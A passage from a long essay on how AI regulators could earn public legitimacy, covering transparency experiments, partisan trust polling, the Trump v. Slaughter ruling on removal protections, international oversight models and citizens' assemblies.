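In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues described imaginary decisions in Swedish schools to participants and varied how much they revealed about how representatives had made those decisions. Openness made participants more willing to accept the procedure. But representatives who met in private and carefully explained themselves afterwards generally did as well as those who met in public. An open meeting had an advantage only when the representatives listened and argued in an almost ideal way.

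The subject of the decision also matters. In another Swedish experiment, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), de Fine Licht found that openness helped with choices about culture and leisure, but not with choices that traded money against human life or well-being. People may accept such trade-offs more easily when they don't see them. This is discouraging for an AI agency, whose hardest decisions would involve these trade-offs.

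In *Can Decision Transparency Increase Citizen Trust in Regulatory Agencies?* (2021), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues showed a representative sample of Dutch people information about decisions by three real regulators. The information raised trust in only one of them. Together these experiments suggest that publishing reasons usually does little harm and sometimes helps, but that no agency should expect a large increase in trust.

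Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to public trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as an unemployment total, reduced trust only slightly. Saying only in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

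False certainty can do more damage than admitted uncertainty once the facts change. In an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines, *The Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave people either a confident or a cautious announcement, followed by less favourable evidence. People's opinion of the vaccine fell further after the confident version. Phillips described the same mistake, on a much larger scale, in the handling of BSE.

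### AI tests that nobody can publish in full

An AI regulator could copy the EU's rule that the regulator, not the company, decides what stays confidential. It would have to distinguish commercial secrets from dangerous ones. Disclosing how a developer trained its model might help rivals, but the public's interest in safety could outweigh the developer's loss, as it did for glyphosate. A prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon would have to stay secret regardless.

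The database of studies would transfer well to AI oversight. The regulator could require developers to report each formal safety test before running it, so that they couldn't quietly discard a bad result. A public entry could list the model, the type of danger and the date without revealing the method. The rule would have to cover only tests that a company intends to use as evidence for release, because engineers run informal tests all the time and the regulator would otherwise receive too many notifications to handle.

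Open board meetings like the FSA's would suit an AI agency's decisions about general policy, such as how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. The agency would have to discuss a particular model's weaknesses in private, but it could then publish its reasons and let a panel of security-cleared scientists, who work for neither the agency nor the developer, check the evidence it had withheld. The Swedish school experiments suggest that giving reasons might be nearly as good as holding an open meeting, but nobody in those experiments had to accept that the key evidence was too dangerous to see. Officials in the BSE years also gave reasons, and people later discovered that they had left out the most important doubt.

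The agency should therefore publish the limits of its tests alongside the results. For example, it should say "our testers could not get the model to design a virus in six weeks" rather than "the model cannot design a virus". The first claim is weaker, but it leaves the agency less open to criticism if somebody later succeeds.

None of this would remove a conflict of interest in the institution itself. The US government's AI testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Its testers may be as honest as Phillips believed the agriculture ministry's officials were. But after an accident with a model they had tested, the public would have the same reason for suspicion as British beef consumers had in 1996, and even less chance of seeing the evidence.

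## Partisan neutrality: when trust in an agency depends on who governs

People can suspect an agency of serving the party in power as well as the industry it regulates. An agency has partisan neutrality if it applies the law in the same way whichever party governs, and perceived neutrality if supporters of every party believe that it does. Formal independence is only legal protection from politicians, so an agency can have it without being seen as neutral. The Federal Reserve has some of the strongest such protection in American government, yet for most of this century Americans had more confidence in its chair when their own party held the presidency. An agency whose head can be dismissed at any time might still apply the law even-handedly and be trusted to do so.

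In the United States, most supporters of both parties want more regulation of AI. Supporters of one party had more confidence in the government to regulate it, but after the presidency changed parties, supporters of the other did.

### Agreement on rules, disagreement about rulers

In October 2026 Navigator Research found that 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. The gap was wider in a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Some Democrats may have used that question to criticise a Republican administration.

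Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with those from February 2026. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
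|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The US government | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| US companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, by 16 points. In 2026, Democrats were more likely to doubt it, by 13 points, a swing of 29 points. The national share who doubted it rose only from 62 to 67 per cent, which hides most of this change. The parties' opinions of companies also moved apart, by 13 points, so part of the swing may reflect changing attitudes to AI or to the companies' relations with the White House, but the swing was more than twice as large for the government. Most Republicans still doubted the government with their own president in charge, so a new federal regulator couldn't count on the trust of either party.

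Opinion divides much more sharply when pollsters name politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 73 per cent of Democrats but only 8 per cent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. The centre stresses that this was the smallest party gap among eight issues, and that AI drew the most "about the same" answers. The comparison is fair, since the gaps on immigration and inflation were about ten points wider, but 65 points is still a very large gap. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, shows the same contrast. Some 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 4 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy.

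In Verasight's June poll, an encouraging exception, Democrats were about as willing as Republicans to give the government the final say on AI safety, even under a Republican president. Perceived legitimacy may therefore be less partisan than trust. Some Democrats seem to think that the government has the right to decide but that the people now running it will decide badly.

### The appeal of a bipartisan agency

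Neither party has much public trust on AI to pass on to a regulator. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job.

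An obvious answer is an agency that belongs to neither party. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,200 registered voters, taken in the same week, 74 per cent supported a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to a release on HarrisX's *Our Partnerships* page. The release doesn't include a party breakdown or the question's wording.

The 74 per cent figure probably overstates settled support. Only 58 per cent of the same voters said there should be more AI regulation, so at least 16 per cent supported a new regulator without saying they wanted more regulation. Some may have liked the idea of a single competent body replacing a muddled system. Others probably liked the word "bipartisan", which fits a HarrisX poll two months later in which 79 per cent of voters said Trump should try to work with the Democrats.

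A bipartisan agency reserves seats for both parties so that they can watch each other, while a non-partisan one tries to choose people for whom party doesn't matter. A board that contains both parties might not reassure the 39 per cent who trust neither. They may have more in common with the people who told Navigator that they trusted independent experts.

### What happened to the health agencies

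The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) show how much trust in an agency can change when a new president takes office. The FDA approves vaccines, and the CDC advises on who should get them. KFF, a health research organisation, regularly asks Americans whether they trust each agency to provide reliable information about vaccines.

| Agency and date | Democrats | Republicans |
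|---|---|---|
| FDA, September 2023 | 86% | 42% |
| FDA, April 2025 | 67% | 52% |
| CDC, September 2023 | 88% | 40% |
| CDC, April 2025 | 70% | 51% |
| CDC, early 2026 | 55% | 43% |

The FDA figures come from WYDaily (2025), and the CDC's April 2025 figures come from NewsNation's *Fewer than half of Americans trust FDA, CDC to do their job*. The CDC's 2023 figures are calculated from the changes reported in KFF's *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, and the latest ones come from KFF (2026).

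The gap between the parties shrank, from 44 points to 15 for the FDA, but mainly because Democrats lost trust, which is not a gain in neutrality. A better sign of perceived neutrality is how little each side's trust moves when the government changes. Both health agencies did badly by that measure between 2023 and 2025, with swings of 29 points. Pew happened to find a swing of the same size on AI, which has no dedicated regulator yet.

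In all three cases, Democrats lost roughly twice as much trust as Republicans gained. If that happened at every change of government, trust would fall further each time. One change of president is too little evidence of such a pattern, but AP-NORC (2026) also found a net decline in trust. The share of Americans with high trust in federal information about health care fell from 26 to 16 per cent between 2024 and 2026, and AP-NORC attributes the declines in its survey mainly to shifts along party lines.

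Party loyalty explains only part of the shift in trust, because the agencies changed too. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in 2025, and in early 2026 the administration changed the recommended schedule of childhood vaccines. A Democrat who trusted the CDC's advice in 2023 and rejected it in 2026 may have been responding to the advice itself rather than to the party in power.

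A separate poll by Harvard researchers and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, supports this reading. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* reports that trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats between 2025 and 2026, and rose from 63 to 67 per cent among Republicans. KFF found a fall among Republicans over much the same period, so it is unclear whether their trust rose or fell. But trust also fell by 30 points among independents, who had no party's defeat to resent. Trust in state health departments dropped from 80 to 66 per cent (de Beaumont Foundation, *Poll*), although the federal government doesn't run them. A federal AI regulator that people saw as partisan might similarly damage the reputation of state regulators or outside evaluators.

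It is hard to tell from these figures how much of people's trust in an agency reflects party loyalty and how much reflects their judgement of its conduct. The same could be true of an AI agency. Opponents of a new president would have good reason to trust it less if the president's appointees loosened its tests, but some would trust it less even if the appointees changed nothing.

### A British comparison

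Trust in Britain's Food Standards Agency rose after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and by mid-2025 only 1 per cent of people who knew something about the agency distrusted it.

That figure isn't broken down by party, but it means that few supporters of any large party could distrust the agency. If one party's supporters made up a quarter of the people surveyed, and everyone who distrusted the agency supported that party, only 4 per cent of its supporters would distrust the agency. One party's supporters could still be much more lukewarm about the agency than another's.

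The British agency has an easier subject because no large party campaigns against food hygiene inspections. Vaccines were already partisan in the United States before 2025. AI safety currently looks more like food hygiene, because majorities in both American parties want more regulation. An agency created now might have time to build a reputation before the parties take opposite sides, though a single ruling against a well-connected company could quickly divide them.

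### How a commission is supposed to stay neutral

The usual American design for a neutral regulator is the multi-member commission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners, and by law no more than three may belong to the same party. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and until 2026 the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

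Each rule covers a weakness in the others. The limit of three leaves room for members from the other party, who can read the files, argue in meetings and publish a dissent if the majority favours a friend. Staggered terms stop a new president from replacing everybody at once. With five seats and seven-year terms, a seat comes free about every 17 months. A president therefore makes roughly three regular appointments in four years, which is enough to win a majority, but only over time. The arrangement depends on removal protection, because a president who can dismiss members at will does not need to wait for their terms to end.

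In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of the reasons the law required. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The limit on party membership didn't protect them, because it caps how many commissioners can come from one party but doesn't guarantee the other party any seats. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he also dismissed Democratic members of other agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

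### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

Chief Justice John Roberts's argument is partly about legitimacy. He argues that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, who answers to the voters. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, and they can't truly do so if the president can't dismiss them. On this view, a commissioner protected from dismissal is more unaccountable than neutral, and may end up serving Congress instead.

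The majority in effect put input legitimacy first. Its argument has some force for AI, because voters would know whom to blame if an agency licensed a model that then caused a disaster. But the polls suggest a drawback. When everyone knows that the president can dismiss the regulator, the president's opponents, who are about half the public in a divided country, have good reason to read each ruling as the president's own.

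The three dissenting justices objected that the ruling upset a practice dating back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. They also asked why only the Federal Reserve, which runs monetary policy, should be exempt. In Lisa Cook's case, the court had justified the exception by citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI regulator could hardly claim.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them in federal court. An agency that licensed frontier models or fined developers would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

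### What Congress could still build

Congress can still protect a body that has no executive power. *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, from Democracy Docket, quotes the majority as saying that Congress may set up "independent agencies to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. A similar office could test AI models and publish its findings, and a president who released a model against its advice would have to do so publicly. The office probably couldn't force a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market, so someone under the president's control would have to do that.

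The court also didn't decide whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders. Congress might therefore try to protect the head of testing inside an ordinary agency from dismissal, but after this ruling the courts might strike that protection down.

For an agency with real powers, the Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how decisions are made instead of who can be dismissed. Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote that the president's party can't reach alone. The Federal Election Commission, which has six members and no more than three from one party, already needs four votes to act, and it is notorious for deadlock.

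Deadlock at an agency would protect the public from a dangerous new model only if companies needed the agency's approval to release it. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act. If the president dismissed the two members from the other party, the remaining three couldn't act. Under a licensing law, no new model could then be released, even if the president wanted quick approvals. If companies could instead release models unless the commission objected, the dismissals would leave them free to release any model.

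A president could evade the licensing version by filling the empty seats with compliant people who nominally belong to the other party. The Senate could refuse to confirm them, but a Senate controlled by the president's party might confirm them anyway. A president who wanted to punish a company could also leave the seats empty until the company's next model was out of date.

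## Authority across borders: international bodies

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American AI regulator with real powers would probably answer to the president. Only Americans can vote a president out, but American models also affect people in Kenya and Brazil. Supporters of international oversight argue that everyone affected should have a say, that AI's harms cross borders, and that separate national rules give countries a reason to compete by being lenient. These are good reasons to want an international body, but they don't show that one could ever overrule the United States or China.

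### Why national rules may not be enough

A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third, and borders would not contain a virus designed with AI. A government that regulates only its own companies therefore can't fully protect its people.

A government acting alone can still influence foreign AI companies. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell models in Europe, and a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to build separate versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It only works on companies that want European customers, and it doesn't extend to models that a foreign laboratory uses internally.

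To illustrate the argument about competition, suppose two countries have leading AI companies. Lenient oversight earns a country $8 billion because its companies launch sooner, but the extra accidents cost each country $6 billion. The table shows country A's gain or loss.

| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 0 | −$6 billion |
| A is lenient | +$2 billion | −$4 billion |

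A gains $2 billion by being lenient, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both countries are lenient and each loses $4 billion, when they could have lost nothing. A treaty would help if the expected penalty for cheating were more than the $2 billion gain. With a penalty of $10 billion, inspectors would have to catch more than one cheat in five.

These figures are invented, and a race isn't inevitable. If lenient rules did $9 billion of damage at home instead of $6 billion, each country would be better off with strict rules whatever the other did. The race is therefore a bigger problem for moderate risks, or for large ones that governments underestimate. Anyone who thinks AI could easily kill millions of Americans should expect an American government that agreed to regulate without waiting for China.

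Erman and Furendal argue that the people AI affects should be able to influence its regulation. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, he said AI companies were, in effect, running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

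Taken literally, the principle goes too far. American interest rates affect Mexicans, but few people think Mexicans should vote on them. The principle is more persuasive for AI catastrophes, because the people at risk could die and can't opt out. Even then, giving a government a say doesn't necessarily give its people one. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (UN News, 2026), but many national governments don't hold free elections.

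### Sovereignty and distance from voters

A country that lets an international body block AI models gives up a decision its own voters could otherwise control. This is less of a threat to legitimacy because governments join treaties voluntarily and can usually leave. But the right to leave also makes the body's decisions hardest to enforce when a member most wants to disobey them.

Robert Dahl argued in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) that citizens already struggle to control their own government's foreign policy and have even less control over international officials, who are further removed from them. Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that international organisations can improve democracy at home by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and better informing public debate.

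One argument for international testing is that the American government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, so American voters might learn more about their own country's models from foreign inspectors who did publish. Dahl's objection applies much more to an international body that chooses the acceptable level of risk than to one that only tests models, since voters who disagreed with its choice would have nobody to vote out.

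### Whose public counts?

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They share the risks of frontier AI, but their governments have little direct control over the developers.

Any voting rule for an international body would favour some countries over others. One vote per country would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China over a third of the total. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, distributes votes largely by economic size. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of them, enough to veto major decisions that need 85 per cent. A similar rule for AI would probably encourage the countries where AI developers are based to join, but it would also let them protect their own companies.

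By democratic standards of legitimacy, everyone at risk from frontier AI has a claim to a say in an international oversight body. In practice, though, the body most needs acceptance in the United States and China, because those governments could refuse to admit its inspectors. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, neither the American nor the Chinese public favoured international rules over national ones.

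### What makes people trust an international organisation

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested which qualities of an international organisation raise public confidence in it. For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents first read one favourable sentence about an organisation, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

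| What people read about | Type | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Benefits shared equally | Performance | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.37 |
| An equal say for members | Procedure | 0.26 |

On a simple average, procedure raised confidence by 0.38 and performance raised it by 0.43, so neither was clearly more important. This is compatible with the Swedish finding that a welcome result matters about twice as much as a fair process, because nobody in this experiment learned that the organisation had decided against them. Performance here meant a general reputation for solving problems, which is different from getting one's own way.

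An equal say had the smallest effect, which counts against the argument that every country needs a seat. But Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say. People may object to special treatment for major states more than they value an equal say for all.

The effects also depended on the subject. All the qualities except an equal say raised confidence in the IMF. Only the two democratic qualities raised confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, and none had a clear effect on confidence in its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power. If so, an AI body that could block models would have to meet higher standards than one that wrote reports.

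A good process may also make people more patient with poor results. In three survey experiments in Germany and Britain, researchers described international efforts to reduce cross-border air pollution. People were less tolerant of poor results when the process was also poor, while news about the results hardly changed their opinion of the process. This is encouraging for an AI body, which would struggle to prove that it had prevented anything.

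### Leaders are more confident than voters

The 2019 experiment's three researchers and a fourth colleague also compared leaders' confidence in international organisations with the public's. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 599 senior figures from government, political parties, business, the media, research and campaign groups in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. On a scale from 0 to 3, these leaders' average confidence in six international organisations was 1.8, against 1.4 among the public. The gap was 0.6 for the UN, the widest for any organisation, and 0.6 for government officials, the widest for any group of leaders. In the Philippines the public was slightly more confident than the leaders.

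The sample of leaders wasn't random, and the finding is less damning because leaders were also more confident than the public in their own national governments, again by 0.4. They seem to trust institutions more in general, perhaps because they run them. But the officials who would negotiate an AI treaty are the group most likely to overestimate how popular it would be.

In every country studied except the United States, people with less confidence in their national government also tended to have less confidence in international organisations. Many people who distrust their own government would therefore probably distrust an international AI body too.

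### What politicians can do to its reputation

Most people know little about international organisations, so they take cues from people who seem to know more. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2021) tested this on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Participants read praise or criticism of an organisation such as the UN or the World Trade Organization and learned who it came from.

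In *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg report that criticism of international organisations affected public confidence in them more than praise did. Member governments and campaign groups were more persuasive than the organisations themselves. People ignored an organisation's praise of itself, but their confidence in it fell sharply when it admitted mistakes. An AI inspectorate that was honest about the dangers it had missed might therefore lose public confidence, at least at first.

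People were also harder to sway about organisations they had heard debated for years, such as the EU. Hardly anyone has a settled view of an AI body that doesn't exist yet, so the first politicians to attack it could do a lot of damage. But repeated attacks don't always make an organisation seem less legitimate. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, found no general long-run decline in how legitimate citizens think international organisations are.

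A new body's powers and purpose would also affect public confidence in it. In another experiment, Dellmuth and Tallberg described invented organisations to Germans and Americans. People had less confidence in organisations with extensive authority over member states. This creates a dilemma for AI, because a body without authority can't stop a dangerous model. People also had more confidence in a body that kept the peace than in one that promoted free trade, so they might accept a strong AI body more readily if they saw it as a security organisation rather than an economic one.

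### Trust in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

There is little polling on a global AI regulator, but Pew has asked people whether they trust the EU, the U.S. and China, the three powers most likely to shape international rules, to regulate AI. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate American samples, in the first half of 2025. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the median results.

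| Can it regulate AI effectively? | Trust it | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People trusted the EU with authority over AI almost as much as they trusted their own countries, for which the median was 55 per cent. Even Americans trusted it about as much as they trusted the United States (43 against 44 per cent), and fewer distrusted it (40 against 47 per cent).

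Europe's lead isn't universal, and an overseer that reassures people in one country might easily alarm people in another. About a third or fewer of Mexicans, Argentines and Brazilians trusted the EU on AI, while at least six in ten Nigerians, Kenyans, Indians and Israelis trusted the United States. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7 per cent of people in Japan trusted it.

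People's trust in a power to regulate AI also reflects their general opinion of that power. Among Poles who liked the EU, 61 per cent trusted it on AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who didn't. Only about four in ten Greeks trusted the EU, and they were also the least likely of any public surveyed to trust their own country (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The Greek results fit the idea that people who distrust institutions at home extend that distrust to institutions abroad.

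Pew did not survey the Chinese public, one of the two that matter most in practice. The EU is also an unusual international body, with a directly elected parliament and courts that can enforce its laws, so its score is weak evidence of how people would judge a UN agency.

### A treaty with an agency to enforce it

Americans seem much more supportive of international enforcement when pollsters describe a specific danger. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. Experts from both sides had checked the text. Respondents rated arguments for and against a treaty before giving their own view.

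After hearing arguments on both sides, 74 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to work for a weapons ban and an international agency to enforce it, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The arguments in favour convinced between 74 and 81 per cent. The arguments against, including that enemies could gain the upper hand by using weapons that America had given up, convinced between 60 and 64 per cent. At least a third of respondents must have found an argument on each side convincing.

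This is better evidence than an ordinary poll, because respondents had heard the case against the proposal and still supported it. Support had fallen from 81 per cent in March 2024, probably too large a drop to be chance. The respondents came from online panels, and they judged one proposal instead of choosing between overseers. When Navigator made Americans choose, only 21 per cent included an international organisation among the bodies they trusted most.

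The larger difficulty is that people can support a ban on killer robots without giving up anything they use, which isn't true of a ban on a popular AI model.

### Inspectors, scientists and clubs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts, take measurements and install seals and cameras. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

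The system has failed in two ways. Inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In North Korea, the inspectors did their job, but no outside power stopped the country from expelling them in 2002, announcing that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and testing a bomb in 2006.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they could probably find a giant data centre from its electricity use, but they would struggle to tell what its computers were doing. Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it onto a few drives. An AI inspectorate would also have to look hardest at the most powerful countries, whereas the nuclear treaty's strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build bombs, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose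 which civilian sites to open. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council action against themselves.

Rival powers sometimes accept inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officials visit their missile sites. But the two countries negotiated the treaty as equals and for mutual benefit, which suggests that a deal between the United States and China may be more realistic than a global inspection agency. Such a deal would make the other four-fifths of humanity somewhat safer, but they would have no say in it.

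A scientific panel avoids most of these problems because it has no power. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions, as UN India reported when Guterres announced their appointment. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The panel assesses existing research, so it can't test an unreleased model, but it could help governments agree on the facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done this since 1988. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown but also lets them soften the wording.

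A club of states is a smaller group that agrees on common rules and puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no inspectors with legal powers. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there. An AI club could deny chips or access to its markets to countries that ignored its safety rules. It could start without the agreement of 190 governments, but it would have little effect on AI if the United States stayed out, and people in poorer countries would have good reason to resent rules they had no part in writing.

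Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy when he spoke to the Security Council in November. He said people trust these technologies because somebody held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In aviation, a UN agency sets the standards, but national authorities certify the aircraft and can ground them. If AI oversight were divided in a similar way, national agencies would make the unpopular decisions and have to answer to the public for them.

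### Where the 2026 initiatives stand

None of the year's initiatives has yet created an overseer. The UN's Global Dialogue in July was never meant to produce a treaty (GDN Online). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He would let national approaches differ as long as countries used comparable tests (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But he leaves office at the end of December (The Munich Eye, *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework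 within a year at Barbados summit*), so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the deadline.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed.

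Britain's plan is the most ambitious. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027.

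The G20 works by consensus, and the American president is openly hostile. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). That month he gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The other members could go ahead without him, as they did in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at a Johannesburg summit that the United States boycotted. But a compact without the United States would not bind the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

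China has been more willing to propose new institutions. In July 2025 it suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Only 13 per cent of Americans trust China to regulate AI, so an American president could easily turn voters against such a body.

Britain is putting the international talks ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail in late 2027, Britain will have spent a year without legal powers that Parliament could have granted.

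## Representation by lot: citizens' assemblies

International talks give people a say only through their governments, whereas a citizens' assembly would give a few of them a direct say. Supporters hope that everyone else will accept the result because the members are people like themselves. Surveys and experiments partly support this hope. People are fairly positive about assemblies that advise politicians but much less positive about assemblies that replace them, and an assembly does little to make people accept an unwelcome decision if the government ignores its advice.

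### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes each step.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers sent each one a link to a short questionnaire. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four full days.

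The organisers chose the 40 members from 177 volunteers by stratified lottery, because a simple draw would have reproduced whatever was unusual about the volunteers. They set targets for age, sex, education and political leaning, then adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would match the targets as closely as possible. University graduates made up 49 per cent of the volunteers but 38 per cent of the members.

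Members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and met two Swiss parliamentarians. On the second day they questioned Salathé and another specialist.

**Deliberation.** Participants worked in small groups with facilitators, whose job was to give everyone a chance to speak. The groups identified eight clusters of issues and cut them to five.

On the last day, the members worked together to debate draft proposals, vote where they had to choose, and correct the wording. They approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit good practice, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

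After an assembly makes its proposals, the government or parliament should explain which ones it accepts and why. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as a separate stage. The Swiss assembly was a university project, so no government had promised to reply.

Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made citizens' assemblies a permanent part of government, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper that proposes assemblies to decide how companies may use people's data. Members of a permanent assembly can at least ask what happened to its earlier advice.

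### What a lottery can promise

Suppose that 55 per cent of the public want strict limits on frontier AI, and that everyone invited to the assembly accepts. On average, 55 of 100 randomly chosen members will want strict limits, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. About 13 per cent of draws will have 49 or fewer supporters of strict limits, and another 5 per cent will produce a tie.

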